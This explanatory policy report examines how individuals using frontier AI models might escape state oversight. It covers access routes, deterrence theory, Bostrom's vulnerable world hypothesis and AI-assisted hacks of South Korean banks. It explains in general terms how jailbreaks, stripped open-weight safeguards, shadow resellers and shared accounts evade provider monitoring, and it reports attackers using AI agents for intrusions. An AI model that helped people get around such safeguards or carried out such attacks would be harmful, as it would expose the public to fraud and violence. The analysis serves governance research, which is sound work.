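# Individuals with frontier AI models: the harm they can do outside state oversight, and the options for governing access

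## What is a frontier-level model, and how does one person get to use it?

A frontier-level AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the best capability available at the time. In late 2026, the strongest public ones come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and members of the public can use them by paying for a subscription. States restrain one another through military threats, treaties and export controls, and restrain their own residents through police and courts. Police and courts have usually been enough to restrain individuals (one person, or a few people, without the direction or backing of a state or a large organisation), because a person acting alone could rarely do as much damage as an army. That may no longer be true, because frontier-level models supply expertise and labour that a lone person would otherwise have to recruit.

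### What the models can do

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, puts the cost of training one at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, which rules out building one at home. Running a finished model costs far less. Developers also connect models to tools such as a web browser or a command line. The resulting system, called an agent, can act, look at the result and carry on until the task is done.

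In September 2026 Anthropic published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in which a computer can check every step. It took one researcher and dozens of AI agents 11 days. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a repeat two months later, in which 1,000 agents running an early version of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 model reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering them. The agents were given a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 smaller results from the earlier run. Even so, one person can now start an amount of skilled work that used to need a team. Someone plotting a crime would also need fewer accomplices, who might talk to the police.

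A second case is closer to actual harm. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard on digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message comes from its claimed sender, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's Mythos Preview model found an attack that in effect halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The one researcher involved knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in HAWK's branch of cryptography, and mostly gave project-management advice. Nobody was at risk, because no system in use relied on HAWK.

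Most people could not afford these showpieces. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $40 per million output tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). Martin's figures imply roughly 2 billion output tokens for the Fermat run, or about $80,000 before the cost of input. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collects data on forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in today's money. A typical plotter could not have afforded such a run, though a successful thief could. The price is falling, as the equivalent model cost $50 per million output tokens in June. Fable 5.2 also still fails at more than half of the real freelance projects that make up the Remote Labor Index, where it scores 41.3%.

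### Hosted and open-weight models

A hosted model runs on its developer's or a cloud company's computers. The customer sends a request over the internet and gets an answer. Because every request passes through the host's machines, the host can log requests, refuse to answer them and close the customer's account. It can also quickly update its filters if somebody finds a way around them.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone can copy them and run the model without the developer's involvement. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best hosted ones. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains that the developer can no longer monitor how people use the model, spot a pattern of abuse, trace an incident to its source or withdraw the model. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, wrote the framework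 with Z.AI, a Chinese company that acknowledges these limits even though it has an interest in releasing open-weight models and does so itself.

Rescorla describes two layers of safeguards on hosted models. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and they add safety classifiers, which are separate models that read requests and answers and block or flag the dangerous ones. A jailbreak is an input that gets past these safeguards, so that the model gives help it should have refused. Rescorla judges the safeguards "modestly effective" on hosted models and sees an arms race, with no end in sight, between those who build them and those who break them. On an open-weight model, the user has the advantage because they can leave out the classifiers and retrain the model until it stops refusing.

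When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5.2, a less capable model usually answers instead. When an earlier version launched in June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that this happened in under 5% of sessions on average, and acknowledged that some of the flagged requests were harmless.

### The routes to a model

Most people get access through an **ordinary account**. Fable 5.2 is open to individual subscribers and to developers who pay by use, and by default Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. The provider is therefore best placed to notice misuse, and is often the only party that can. For some eligible customers, however, Anthropic has agreed to keep no data. Spending limits do little to stop a person with money. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of controls on models in use, recorded a limit of $200,000 a month in May 2026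 for Anthropic's top standard tier, which customers reach by buying credit. The HAWK project's spending would have been within that limit.

The provider knows more about the user of a **vetted account** than of a public one, and blocks fewer of their requests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everybody and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. The obvious weak point is misuse by someone inside an approved organisation, though either the employer or the provider might notice it.

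**Cloud platforms and resellers** add another firm between the developer and the customer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Fable 5.2 through their cloud services. Anthropic runs the model on some of these services and the cloud company runs it on others, so one firm may hold the customer's identity and another the customer's requests. *Beyond Training* lists permission systems that let a business decide which staff can use which models, and classes them as controls for cooperative users. These systems help an honest business manage its staff's access, but do nothing to stop a customer who intends to misuse the model.

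People can also buy access from unauthorised resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a commercial market in "shadow APIs" (an API is the interface through which one program sends requests to another), which offer frontier models at a discount and ignore the providers' regional limits. Many of the buyers are innocent, such as researchers in countries the providers do not serve and students who cannot afford the full price, so a malicious buyer is harder to pick out. The provider sees many customers' requests mixed together in the reseller's account, and only the reseller could tell which customer sent each one.

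Using **someone else's account** causes a similar confusion on a smaller scale. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (2026) compares such practices with the providers' terms of use. They range from lending an account to a friend to running a relay that passes strangers' requests to a model, free or for payment. The account's owner may notice unfamiliar activity or an unusual bill. The provider may notice it too, but its records show the owner's name rather than the user's. Identity checks at sign-up have the same limit because they establish only who opened the account.

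**Stolen weights** would free the thief from the host completely, but few individuals could steal them. As Zhang summarises, the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, sorts potential thieves into five levels. The second level is one competent person with a few weeks, personal equipment and a budget of up to $10,000, and the third is criminal syndicates and insiders. Google DeepMind judges in its safety policy that the people who would gain most from a model's help with chemical or biological weapons are unlikely to pose a serious threat of theft at the third level. An employee with access, or an organised group that later passes the weights on, is a more plausible thief. The developer might detect the theft, but it could not see how people used the model afterwards.

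The remaining option is to **download** an open-weight model and run it without a provider. Hardware is the main constraint. Small models run on a laptop, but the largest need specialised chips, and Zhang puts the price of one at about $40,000. Tse and colleagues conclude that the danger from frontier open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced actors. But they also note that a skilled team can strip out the safeguards once and republish the result for ordinary users to run, which somewhat weakens that conclusion. A person who cannot buy the chips can rent them, and the cloud company then knows who is renting, though not necessarily what for. If the person uses a copy hosted by a company, that company can log and refuse requests like any other host.

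### What a state can notice, prevent and punish

State oversight means a state's ability to notice, prevent or punish what a person does, either directly or by placing duties on companies. No state is among those who might notice misuse on these access routes. With hosted models, the state depends heavily on what the provider has recorded and chooses or is required to pass on.

There may be little time to notice misuse before it causes harm. Zhang cites a database of American terrorism cases from 1980 to 2016. Among the 272 with usable dates, about one in five went from planning to completion within ten days, and one in twenty in under a day. In computer intrusions, the attack is already under way when defenders detect it. The security firm Mandiant found that in 2025 the median intruder had been inside a network for 14 days before detection. As Zhang acknowledges, the terrorism and intrusion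 figures measure different phases, and neither set comes from a study of AI misuse. But they suggest how quickly a provider would have to warn the police for the warning to be useful.

A state may fail to detect harm in advance, or it may know about the harm but be unable to reach the attacker, and these failures call for different remedies. If a person plans an attack using a downloaded model on private hardware, the planning may leave no record elsewhere, and the first sign is the damage. A known attacker may be out of reach because they live under a government that will not hand over suspects, or because they died in the attack. Better monitoring helps detect hidden planning but does little about an attacker in an uncooperative country. Even when the damage is visible, the state may be unable to establish who caused it. This task, known as attribution, is harder when the model keeps no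 logs.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of published weights as a shared international problem because the risks cross borders and nobody can reverse a release. A government can order a host on its territory to close an account, but it has no equivalent power over copies of the weights that people in other countries have already made.

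### Which individuals

"An individual with AI" could be a bored teenager or a trained virologist. Zhang's taxonomy separates people by six attributes: skill with AI, prior knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A lone actor, or a cluster of up to four people who share all the work, is at the lowest level for organisation but can be at any level for the other five.

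One of Zhang's example profiles is a radicalised microbiology graduate student who has access to a university laboratory and several months to spare, but less than $1,000 and little experience with AI. Another is a criminal group of five with rented infrastructure, a moderate budget and decent AI skills, who know little about their target and want a payoff within a week. Both could be labelled "moderately capable", but the student already has the relevant knowledge and would gain mainly from help with planning, while the criminals need the model to supply knowledge they lack.

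Each of them gains uplift, the increase in a person's ability to do harm that comes from using a model. Researchers estimate it in trials that compare people using a model with a similar group using ordinary tools such as internet search. The result depends on who takes part, because a model that adds nothing for an expert may help a beginner a good deal. A trial with novices is therefore weak evidence of how much the microbiologist would gain.

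AI companies differ in how specifically their safety policies describe the people who might misuse their models. Zhang compared the published policies of twelve developers. Magic, a small AI company, worries about a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. OpenAI's policy mentions "novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia describe nobody in particular. Major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have mostly published no such policies, although they have the least control over their models after release and so the most reason to decide beforehand whom they are worried about.

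All six of Zhang's attributes measure what a person is able to do. The list should also include motive and willingness to be caught, because they affect which harm the person attempts and whether the threat of punishment deters them. A thief wants to stay free to spend the money, and so has reasons to hide and to limit the damage. Someone acting on a grievance or a political cause may want the public to know who did it. A person who expects to die in the attack won't be deterred by the prospect of a trial. Skill and motive also vary independently. The people who most want to kill may be poor at it, and uplift would matter most for them.

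Whether an individual with a frontier-level model can escape the state's control therefore depends on the harm, the individual and how they get access to the model. A fraudster who uses a subscription in their own name is visible to the provider and within reach of the local police. A microbiologist who has downloaded a model and has no wish to survive is much harder to detect and cannot be deterred by punishment, but still has to get the materials from somewhere.

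## Why might deterrence fail against an individual when it works against states?

Deterrence prevents an act by making its author expect a cost greater than the gain. The case for thinking that it fails against an individual with a frontier-level model has five premises:

1. A threat restrains people only if they think the punishment likely enough, and mind it enough, to outweigh what they want.
2. States nearly always meet that condition when the act is a catastrophic attack. Some individuals don't.
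3. So far, most individuals who wanted to do catastrophic harm have lacked the ability.
4. Frontier-level models give that ability to more of them.
5. Where enough people have both the wish and the ability, one of them will sooner or later succeed unless somebody stops them in advance.

If this argument is right, states can't rely on punishment and have to limit what such people can do. The fourth premise depends on how much the models help an attacker, which may well differ between hacking and weapons. The rest of the argument depends partly on logic and partly on how many dangerous people there are.

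### When a threat restrains a person

Suppose a crime would bring someone a gain of b. Let p be the chance that the state identifies and punishes them, and c the cost of the punishment as they feel it. They refrain when

b < p × c.

An embezzler might have the chance to steal $50,000 and be willing to pay $1 million to stay out of prison. If the chance of punishment is 10%, the expected cost is $100,000 and the theft isn't worth it. If the chance is 2%, the expected cost falls to $20,000, which is less than the embezzler would gain.

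Deterrence depends on the person's own estimate of each quantity. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) explains that deterrence requires an adversary to perceive the threat, weigh the consequences and change its behavior to avoid them. The paper is discussing an AI system outside human control, but a delusional person can also fail to meet these conditions.

Deterrence fails most simply when an attacker is unlikely to be caught. A model may lower the chance of being caught by reducing the need for accomplices. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also expect that AI-assisted attacks may be harder to trace, which could tempt people who think they can stay hidden.

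The probability of punishment, p, combines the chance that the state identifies the attacker with the chance that it then punishes them. If the state identifies a hacker but the hacker's own government refuses to make the arrest, p is still zero.

The condition also fails when c means little to the person. For somebody who intends to die in the attack, c is close to zero, so p times c is too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom concludes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that deterrence would be inadequate for sufficiently destructive technologies even if the police were certain to catch every perpetrator.

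Safe havens matter most for profitable computer crime against foreigners, because few governments would knowingly shelter a mass murderer. For mass killing, the bigger worry is people who don't care about prison.

The formula leaves out the chance of success, q. People discount a gain by their chance of getting it, so the comparison should be between q × b and p × c. For a lone amateur who wanted to start an epidemic, q has been close to zero, so there was little point in trying, whatever the penalty. Some of the restraint credited to deterrence may instead be due to would-be attackers' lack of skill.

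Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes this the centre of his worry about misuse in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). The same person has rarely had both the skill and the wish to cause a disaster. Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not Be Mature Enough for Advanced AI* quotes his image of a "disturbed loner" whom AI makes as capable as a virologist with a PhD. In the terms above, the model raises q but leaves p and c unchanged.

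### Why states are easier to restrain

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists what deterrence between states requires. Both sides must understand which actions are off limits, and each must be able to see when the other takes one. The side making the threat must be able and willing to carry it out, and the threatened loss must be large enough. The other side must respond to potential gains and losses roughly as expected.

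States are well suited to deterrence because they have territory they can't move, cities they don't want to lose, and leaders who mostly hope to stay alive and in office. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had nuclear forces that could survive a first strike and hit back, so neither could expect to gain by attacking. An individual may have no fixed address or property worth threatening, and may plan unnoticed.

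Deterrence between states has not been shown to be reliable. Bostrom cites an estimate, based on a record of near misses, that the Cold War had less than a 50% chance of ending without a nuclear war, though other scholars think the danger was low throughout. States also do plenty of harm short of catastrophe. Hendrycks and colleagues note that North Korea has taken billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft, even though its government's location is known.

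The number of actors matters as much as their temperament. Only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom observes that if one actor in a million were inclined to launch a first strike, it wouldn't be very alarming for a handful of actors to have the means, because probably none of them would be so inclined. If many millions of people had the same means, some of them would be inclined to strike first.

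### Mutual sabotage between states

Hendrycks and colleagues apply deterrence to AI development, arguing that the leading powers are already in a position they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

The argument starts with a state that races to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly every cognitive task. Its rivals have a strong reason to stop the project, because the state may be able to dominate them if it succeeds and keeps control, and they are in danger if it loses control. They might first spy on the project, then quietly corrupt its training runs. If that failed, they could openly attack its datacentres or power supply with cyberweapons and, as a last resort, missiles. The largest datacentres are hard to hide, and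 building one underground would take three to five times as long. A government that foresees this has much less to gain from racing, so it holds back or negotiates.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, stress that rivals threaten to disable the project before it is finished, so they don't have to wait for an attack and then prove who was behind it. It also matters little whether the victim ever learns who sabotaged the project, because the prospect of sabotage itself discourages the race.

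Critics doubt that this would work even between states. Political scientists at RAND point out that a state which halts its own project loses about as much as one whose project is wrecked. The threat therefore adds almost nothing to c, and the state may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that rivals could reserve the harshest sabotage for the riskiest methods, above all for handing AI research over entirely to AI systems. A state that avoided those methods could then keep pursuing safer ones. This reply is fair as long as rivals can tell from outside which methods a project is using.

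*Against racing to AGI* (2025) reaches no conclusion on whether such a regime or an open race carries the higher risk of nuclear escalation. MAIM is still a prediction about how states will behave, with no track record like that of nuclear deterrence.

Formal cooperation hasn't got far either. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, by the legal scholars Craig Martin and Michael Kelly (2026), argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. But *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the two presidents' summit in September 2026 ended without a formal AI agreement. Shortly before the summit, American officials had announced plans for an incident line between the two governments.

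MAIM doesn't carry over to individuals, whether or not it works between states. It influences a government's intentions by threatening a large AI project that the government is building. A person who uses a finished model through a subscription, or runs a downloaded one on rented chips, has no project large enough to threaten. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this, writing that mutual sabotage constrains what states intend, but that rogue actors are less predictable, so states have to limit those actors' capabilities. They add that MAIM itself depends on keeping the most dangerous AI in the hands of rational actors.

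One proposal is to limit capability at three points: the specialised chips that run the models, the weights, and the safeguards on publicly available models. The precedent is nuclear material, which the great powers cooperated to keep from terrorists even while they threatened one another.

Keeping AI from non-state actors conflicts with deterrence between states. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that security at the leading AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep the technology from non-state actors, yet weak enough for rival states to observe and sabotage it. Some level of security may do both, since an intelligence service can break into places that a lone thief can't. But no developer can set its security so precisely that only governments can get in, and a criminal might exploit a weakness left open for a rival state.

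### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's argument applies to technology in general, not only AI. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is an alternative history. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if there had been an easy way to make one, such as passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. He calls this case "easy nukes".

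Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon from glass, batteries and magnets. In that world, the physicist Leo Szilard could have tried to keep the discovery secret, but he would have had to tell other physicists why they should stay silent. Governments could have banned nuclear physics, but someone abroad would have made the same discovery. They could also have tried to confiscate the materials, but these were everywhere. Some people would have kept them and used them to make weapons, out of hatred, for extortion or out of curiosity. Bostrom concludes that the world was lucky that nuclear weapons are hard to make.

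The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He sets the bar for devastation at the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. The default condition has three features:

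- States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They can't watch and intervene well enough to make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to do something that nearly everyone condemns.
- The world has limited capacity for global governance, with no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People and states have diverse motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

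A Type-1 vulnerability exists when some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in this default condition, the apocalyptic residual is extremely likely to cause devastation. The easier the technology is to use, the less destructive it has to be to create this vulnerability. If any amateur could make a hydrogen bomb in an afternoon, hundreds of people might each destroy a city without coordinating. If a small nuclear device took five semi-skilled people a year to make, most cities would probably survive. But if the same five people could spend a year making a pathogen able to kill billions, a single success would be enough, and Bostrom expects civilisation would last only a few years.

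Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, and says only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. His paper doesn't show that frontier-level models create a Type-1 vulnerability, but it explains why a threat that restrains almost everybody can still fail.

The same argument applies to attacks that would not end civilisation, such as one that kills a thousand people or shuts down a power grid. But the case for drastic prevention is weaker for these attacks, because a society can survive an occasional disaster of that size and learn from it.

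### The arithmetic of many attempts

Suppose that k determined people each have a chance s of succeeding in a given year, independently of one another. The chance that a particular person fails is 1 − s, and the chance that all of them fail is (1 − s)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − s)^k.

The numbers below are illustrations and not estimates.

| Each person's chance of success in a year | At least one success, 120 people | At least one success, 60 people |
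|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11% | 6% |
| 1% | 70% | 45% |
| 10% | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

When each attacker is very unlikely to succeed, halving the number of attackers nearly halves the yearly risk. If each has a 1% chance of success, halving the number still reduces the risk a lot. At 10%, it makes almost no difference, and keeping the yearly risk down to 10% would mean reducing the 120 people to one. Deterrence and policing mainly reduce k, the number of people who try. A model that helps attackers raises s, each person's chance of success, and an increase from 0.1% to 1% takes the yearly risk from 11% to 70% even if k stays the same. The model may also raise k if people who had thought an attack hopeless begin to try.

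Amodei reasons similarly. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as saying that even if any one person is unlikely to act, the risk builds up across millions of people over a few years.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that no threat would deter. One in a million of the world's population is about 8,000 people. If 1.5% of them made a serious attempt in a given year, k would be 120. Neither fraction is based on data, and Bostrom's is a judgement about how much people vary.

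The independence assumption also matters, because people who rely on the same model or need the same scarce material tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is an even chance that a shared obstacle, such as a safeguard on a widely used model, stops everybody, and that otherwise each person has a 2% chance of success. Each person's overall chance is still 1%, but for 120 people the chance of at least one success drops from 70% to about 46%. The expected number of successes is unchanged, so there would be more of them in the years when the obstacle fails.

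Bostrom expects less benefit from reducing the number of dangerous people than the middle row of the table shows. He thinks halving the apocalyptic residual would cut Type-1 risk by perhaps 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive the next dangerous technology would be. It might let an average person kill a million people or a billion, and he treats each tenfold step as about equally likely. Halving the residual helps only if the technology requires more people than remain, but no more than there were before. A factor of two covers about 0.3 of a tenfold step, which is 5% to 10% of a range three to six steps wide. The table fixes s and the number of successes needed, whereas Bostrom averages over a wide range of possibilities, including many in which one person is enough.

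Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, uses nearly the same formula to ask how long a civilisation can last once many people have the means to end it. If E people have the means and each has a chance P of using it successfully in a year, the chance that civilisation survives for y years is

C(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y).

A civilisation's median lifetime, the point at which survival becomes less likely than not, is about 0.7 / (E × P) years. With 10,000 such people (E) and a yearly chance of one in ten million each (P), it is 700 years. It is also 700 years with a million people at one in a billion each, so if a hundred times more people have the means, the yearly chance per person must fall a hundredfold to keep the median lifetime the same.

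Sotos uses about 180,000 authors from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, as a stand-in for the number of people with advanced biotechnology skills. If each had a one in ten million chance of ending civilisation in a given year, civilisation's median lifetime would be about 39 years. At one in a billion, it would be about 3,900 years. The difference comes entirely from P, the yearly chance per person, which nobody can measure. E, the number of people able to end civilisation, may also be close to zero today, since publishing a biology paper takes far less than that. The model is more useful for showing how a change in E or P would affect the lifetime than for predicting a date.

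It also assigns everyone the same P, which hides the problem for deterrence. Threats can greatly lower the average P by frightening people who were never very likely to act. But if even one person has the means and is certain to use them successfully (P = 1), the chance of survival is zero, however everyone else behaves.

### Ordinary deterrence stops most people

The most natural objection is that the same argument would imply that societies can't cope with ordinary violence. Every country contains people who would like to kill, but most of them never do, and societies get by without perfect policing.

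That is true and shows that k is much smaller than the number of angry people. But societies get by partly because each failure of deterrence has done limited damage. Even well-run states don't prevent every murder, as Bostrom points out, and such failures would do far more damage if individuals became much more destructive. Suppose a million people are tempted by some crime and the threat of prison stops 99.9% of them. A society can tolerate the remaining thousand if the crime is burglary, but not if each of them could destroy a city.

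People are also less willing to do harm as the harm gets worse. Bostrom suggests that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon than would break into computers, though the motives may be similar, and hackers have already held city services to ransom. So k depends on the type of harm. It is large for fraud and extortion, but most of the people involved want money and freedom, and a higher chance of arrest would deter many of them. It is small for mass killing, but a larger share of the people willing to do it wouldn't be deterred by arrest.

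Ordinary deterrence is still useful against individuals because it reduces the number of attempts, which helps most when each attempt is unlikely to succeed. But it can't provide the assurance a government would want if one success were enough for catastrophe.

### Making states answer for their residents

Perhaps a state can deter individuals abroad indirectly, by threatening the government that shelters them. That government has territory and trade to lose, and it can arrest the attackers itself. Bostrom expects states to put similar pressure on each other if biotechnology ever became dangerous enough. A state that failed to control its residents, even out of respect for their privacy, would look to others like a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

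Threatening the host government works best when it knows about the attackers and chooses to tolerate them, because pressure can change that choice. It works less well when the government doesn't know, since no threat can make it arrest someone it hasn't noticed. Even the richest and best-run states have a limited capacity for preventive policing, which is the first feature of Bostrom's default condition. A lone attacker may also live in the country under attack, which leaves no foreign government to threaten.

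The approach also depends on attribution, and a mistake could do more harm than the original attack. A government that mistakes one person's attack for a rival state's may retaliate against that state. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that uncertainty over who carried out an AI-assisted attack could push great powers towards conflict. An incident line like the one planned between Washington and Beijing could let an accused government quickly deny involvement and offer help, but it would do little to find the person responsible.

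North Korea has stolen billions without facing penalties severe enough to stop it, which suggests that other governments are unlikely to punish a state severely for merely overlooking thefts by its residents. Pressure on host states is more credible after mass killing than after fraud, although safe havens are a bigger problem for fraud.

### What an individual still needs from others

Individuals need chips or an account with someone who has them, and for many kinds of harm they also need materials and equipment. States can control access to some of these without knowing anything about a person's motives.

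The historical record supports this reply. Nobody is believed to have acquired a nuclear weapon outside state control, although al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 sarin attack in Tokyo, both tried. Nielsen (2023) recalls in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, thought a crude bomb disturbingly simple to design. The difficulty of getting plutonium protected the public. Bostrom's "easy nukes" story is frightening because he assumes there is no such obstacle.

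A language model can supply knowledge and skilled labour but not scarce materials such as plutonium, so it helps an attacker only a little where such a material is the main barrier. Scarcity offers less protection against biological attacks, because an organism can reproduce and a small release can spread. Computer attacks face almost no material barrier. Software repairs offer some protection, but Hendrycks and colleagues point out that power and water systems may run for years without them.

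Nielsen uses "recipes for ruin" to mean cheap, simple instructions for causing immense destruction, and argues that whether such a recipe exists depends on more than the laws of physics. A pathogen that would devastate one population may do little harm to another that has immunity, and fire is less dangerous in a city with fire engines and building codes. So s depends on the society as well as the technology, and a society can lower it without knowing who intends to attack.

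### How many dangerous people are there, and how able?

Bostrom says little about who belongs to the apocalyptic residual. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects to treating its membership as fixed and emphasizes the experiences that turn people into members. He proposes that totalitarian regimes and ideologies are an important cause. The effect is named after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth.

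If Ćirković is right, deradicalisation can reduce k, and heavy surveillance could increase it by creating the resentment it is meant to contain. That would count against Bostrom's remedy, which relies on intensive surveillance. The mechanism is plausible, but a novel is weak evidence of how large the effect is. Ćirković also suspects that even a Type-1 attack would need some minimum number of people working together, which would give the police accomplices to question. AI agents make this safeguard less reliable because they reduce the need to recruit.

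The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 reply to Bostrom on the blog Overcoming Bias, which Hanson runs, he writes that he has yet to see a data series for guns, bombs, poisons, germs or hacking that supports the common claim that technology is making small groups more destructive. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago, and the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage done by small actors. Hanson also worries that rules written for extreme cases tend to be bad rules, since extreme dangers from too much government are just as easy to imagine.

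Aum Shinrikyo fits Hanson's view fairly well. It was an organisation with members and money, and it released a chemical weapon in a crowded underground system. The attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, but this was far from the mass destruction the cult had hoped for. *Against racing to AGI* observes that even well-resourced governments have struggled to do severe, targeted damage through cyberattacks, including in wartime.

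Attackers won't necessarily be incompetent, though. Axios quotes Amodei as saying that many terrorists are relatively well educated. And the data showing no trend up to 2018 come from a time when expertise was scarce. Sandberg's explanation was that nuclear weapons are no more lethal per dollar than assault rifles, and that the heavier weapons need large support teams. If the need for a team is what has held individuals back, a technology that replaces part of the team could break the pattern without any sign of it in the old data.

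Nielsen doubts that evidence could ever settle the general hypothesis, because it covers every technology people might invent and the only decisive test would be a catastrophe. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium, each grain sealed in a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants have never seen a fire. Once they understand enough chemistry, one of them might be able to start a blaze that consumes the surface. Nielsen hasn't checked the chemistry in detail, but the example shows why a long safe record can mislead if it dates from before anyone knew how to cause the harm.

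The narrower claim about AI is easier to test, because researchers can measure uplift even though they can't count the apocalyptic residual, and investigators can establish what lone attackers have managed to do with a model. Both are evidence about s. When there are many attackers and most fail, the yearly risk is more sensitive to s than to any other quantity in the table.

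## What have lone attackers done with AI in cyberattacks?

On 30 September 2026, news emerged that someone had been using AI agents to break into South Korean banks. The thief took personal data on at least 68,000 people from at least seven financial institutions (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). The attack may have been the work of one person, and it is the best-documented case of its kind.

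### The attacks on South Korean banks

Most of the affected customers were at Yegaram Savings Bank, which reported 40,000, and Shinhan Bank, which reported about 25,000. KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 and Hana Bank 89. The Shinhan data included names, phone numbers, annual incomes and loan limits, which would help a scammer pose as a lender. The known entry points were at the edges of the banks' networks. According to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026), they included a service that brokers use to ask about loans and a system that supports employees working from their phones.

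The main tool was ARTEX, an AI agent for penetration testing, which means attacking a network with its owner's permission to find weak points. A Chinese security engineer who goes by "Autumn" had published it for free earlier in the year, with a notice not to use it on live systems. *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, explains that ARTEX isn't itself a language model and that the user connects it to one, such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek.

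In this case the user mostly connected it to DeepSeek v4.1-flash, and also ran GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It's unclear how much a Claude model contributed to the break-ins. The publicly known questions to Claude are about other things, such as where people sell stolen Korean data. The model that did most of the work isn't from one of the three companies with the strongest public models, so the attack is evidence of what an individual can do with a model somewhat below the frontier.

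The American security firm CrowdStrike found the attacker, who had carelessly left folders on two servers open to anybody. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) describes how the firm linked the attacks to a single internet address. The server there was running ARTEX, and a document in its open folder pointed to a second server, in Hong Kong, where more open folders held the attacker's saved AI sessions. In one session, the user had asked for a security researcher's CV, giving an age of 26 and a university and home town in Guangdong province.

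CrowdStrike has "moderate confidence" that the attacker speaks Chinese and wants money, but that rating doesn't cover whether the attacker is the 26-year-old. The firm thinks the personal details likely belong to the attacker, but *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the firm can't firmly link them. The user had first entered a birth date in September 2007, which would make them 19. A man who answered a phone number from the report told Reuters he knew nothing about it. CrowdStrike describes the attacker as unknown in the title of its own report, *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026).

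The claim that one person carried out the attacks is provisional. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reported on 8 October that the police were still considering whether an organised group was responsible. They had found 28 internet addresses connected with the attacks, most of them used only to hide the attacker's tracks.

### An arrest in Seoul

A week later the Seoul police arrested a 32-year-old man in a separate case, in which much more is known about the hacker. *'모두의 AI 해킹' 시대 왔나…개인정보 820만건 탈취 일당 덜미* (박, 2026), a report for ZDNet Korea, gives the fullest account. The police accuse the man and six accomplices of taking 8.2 million records from about 90 organisations in 13 months. The victims included hospitals, universities, golf courses and funeral companies, and some of the records from private schools concerned children.

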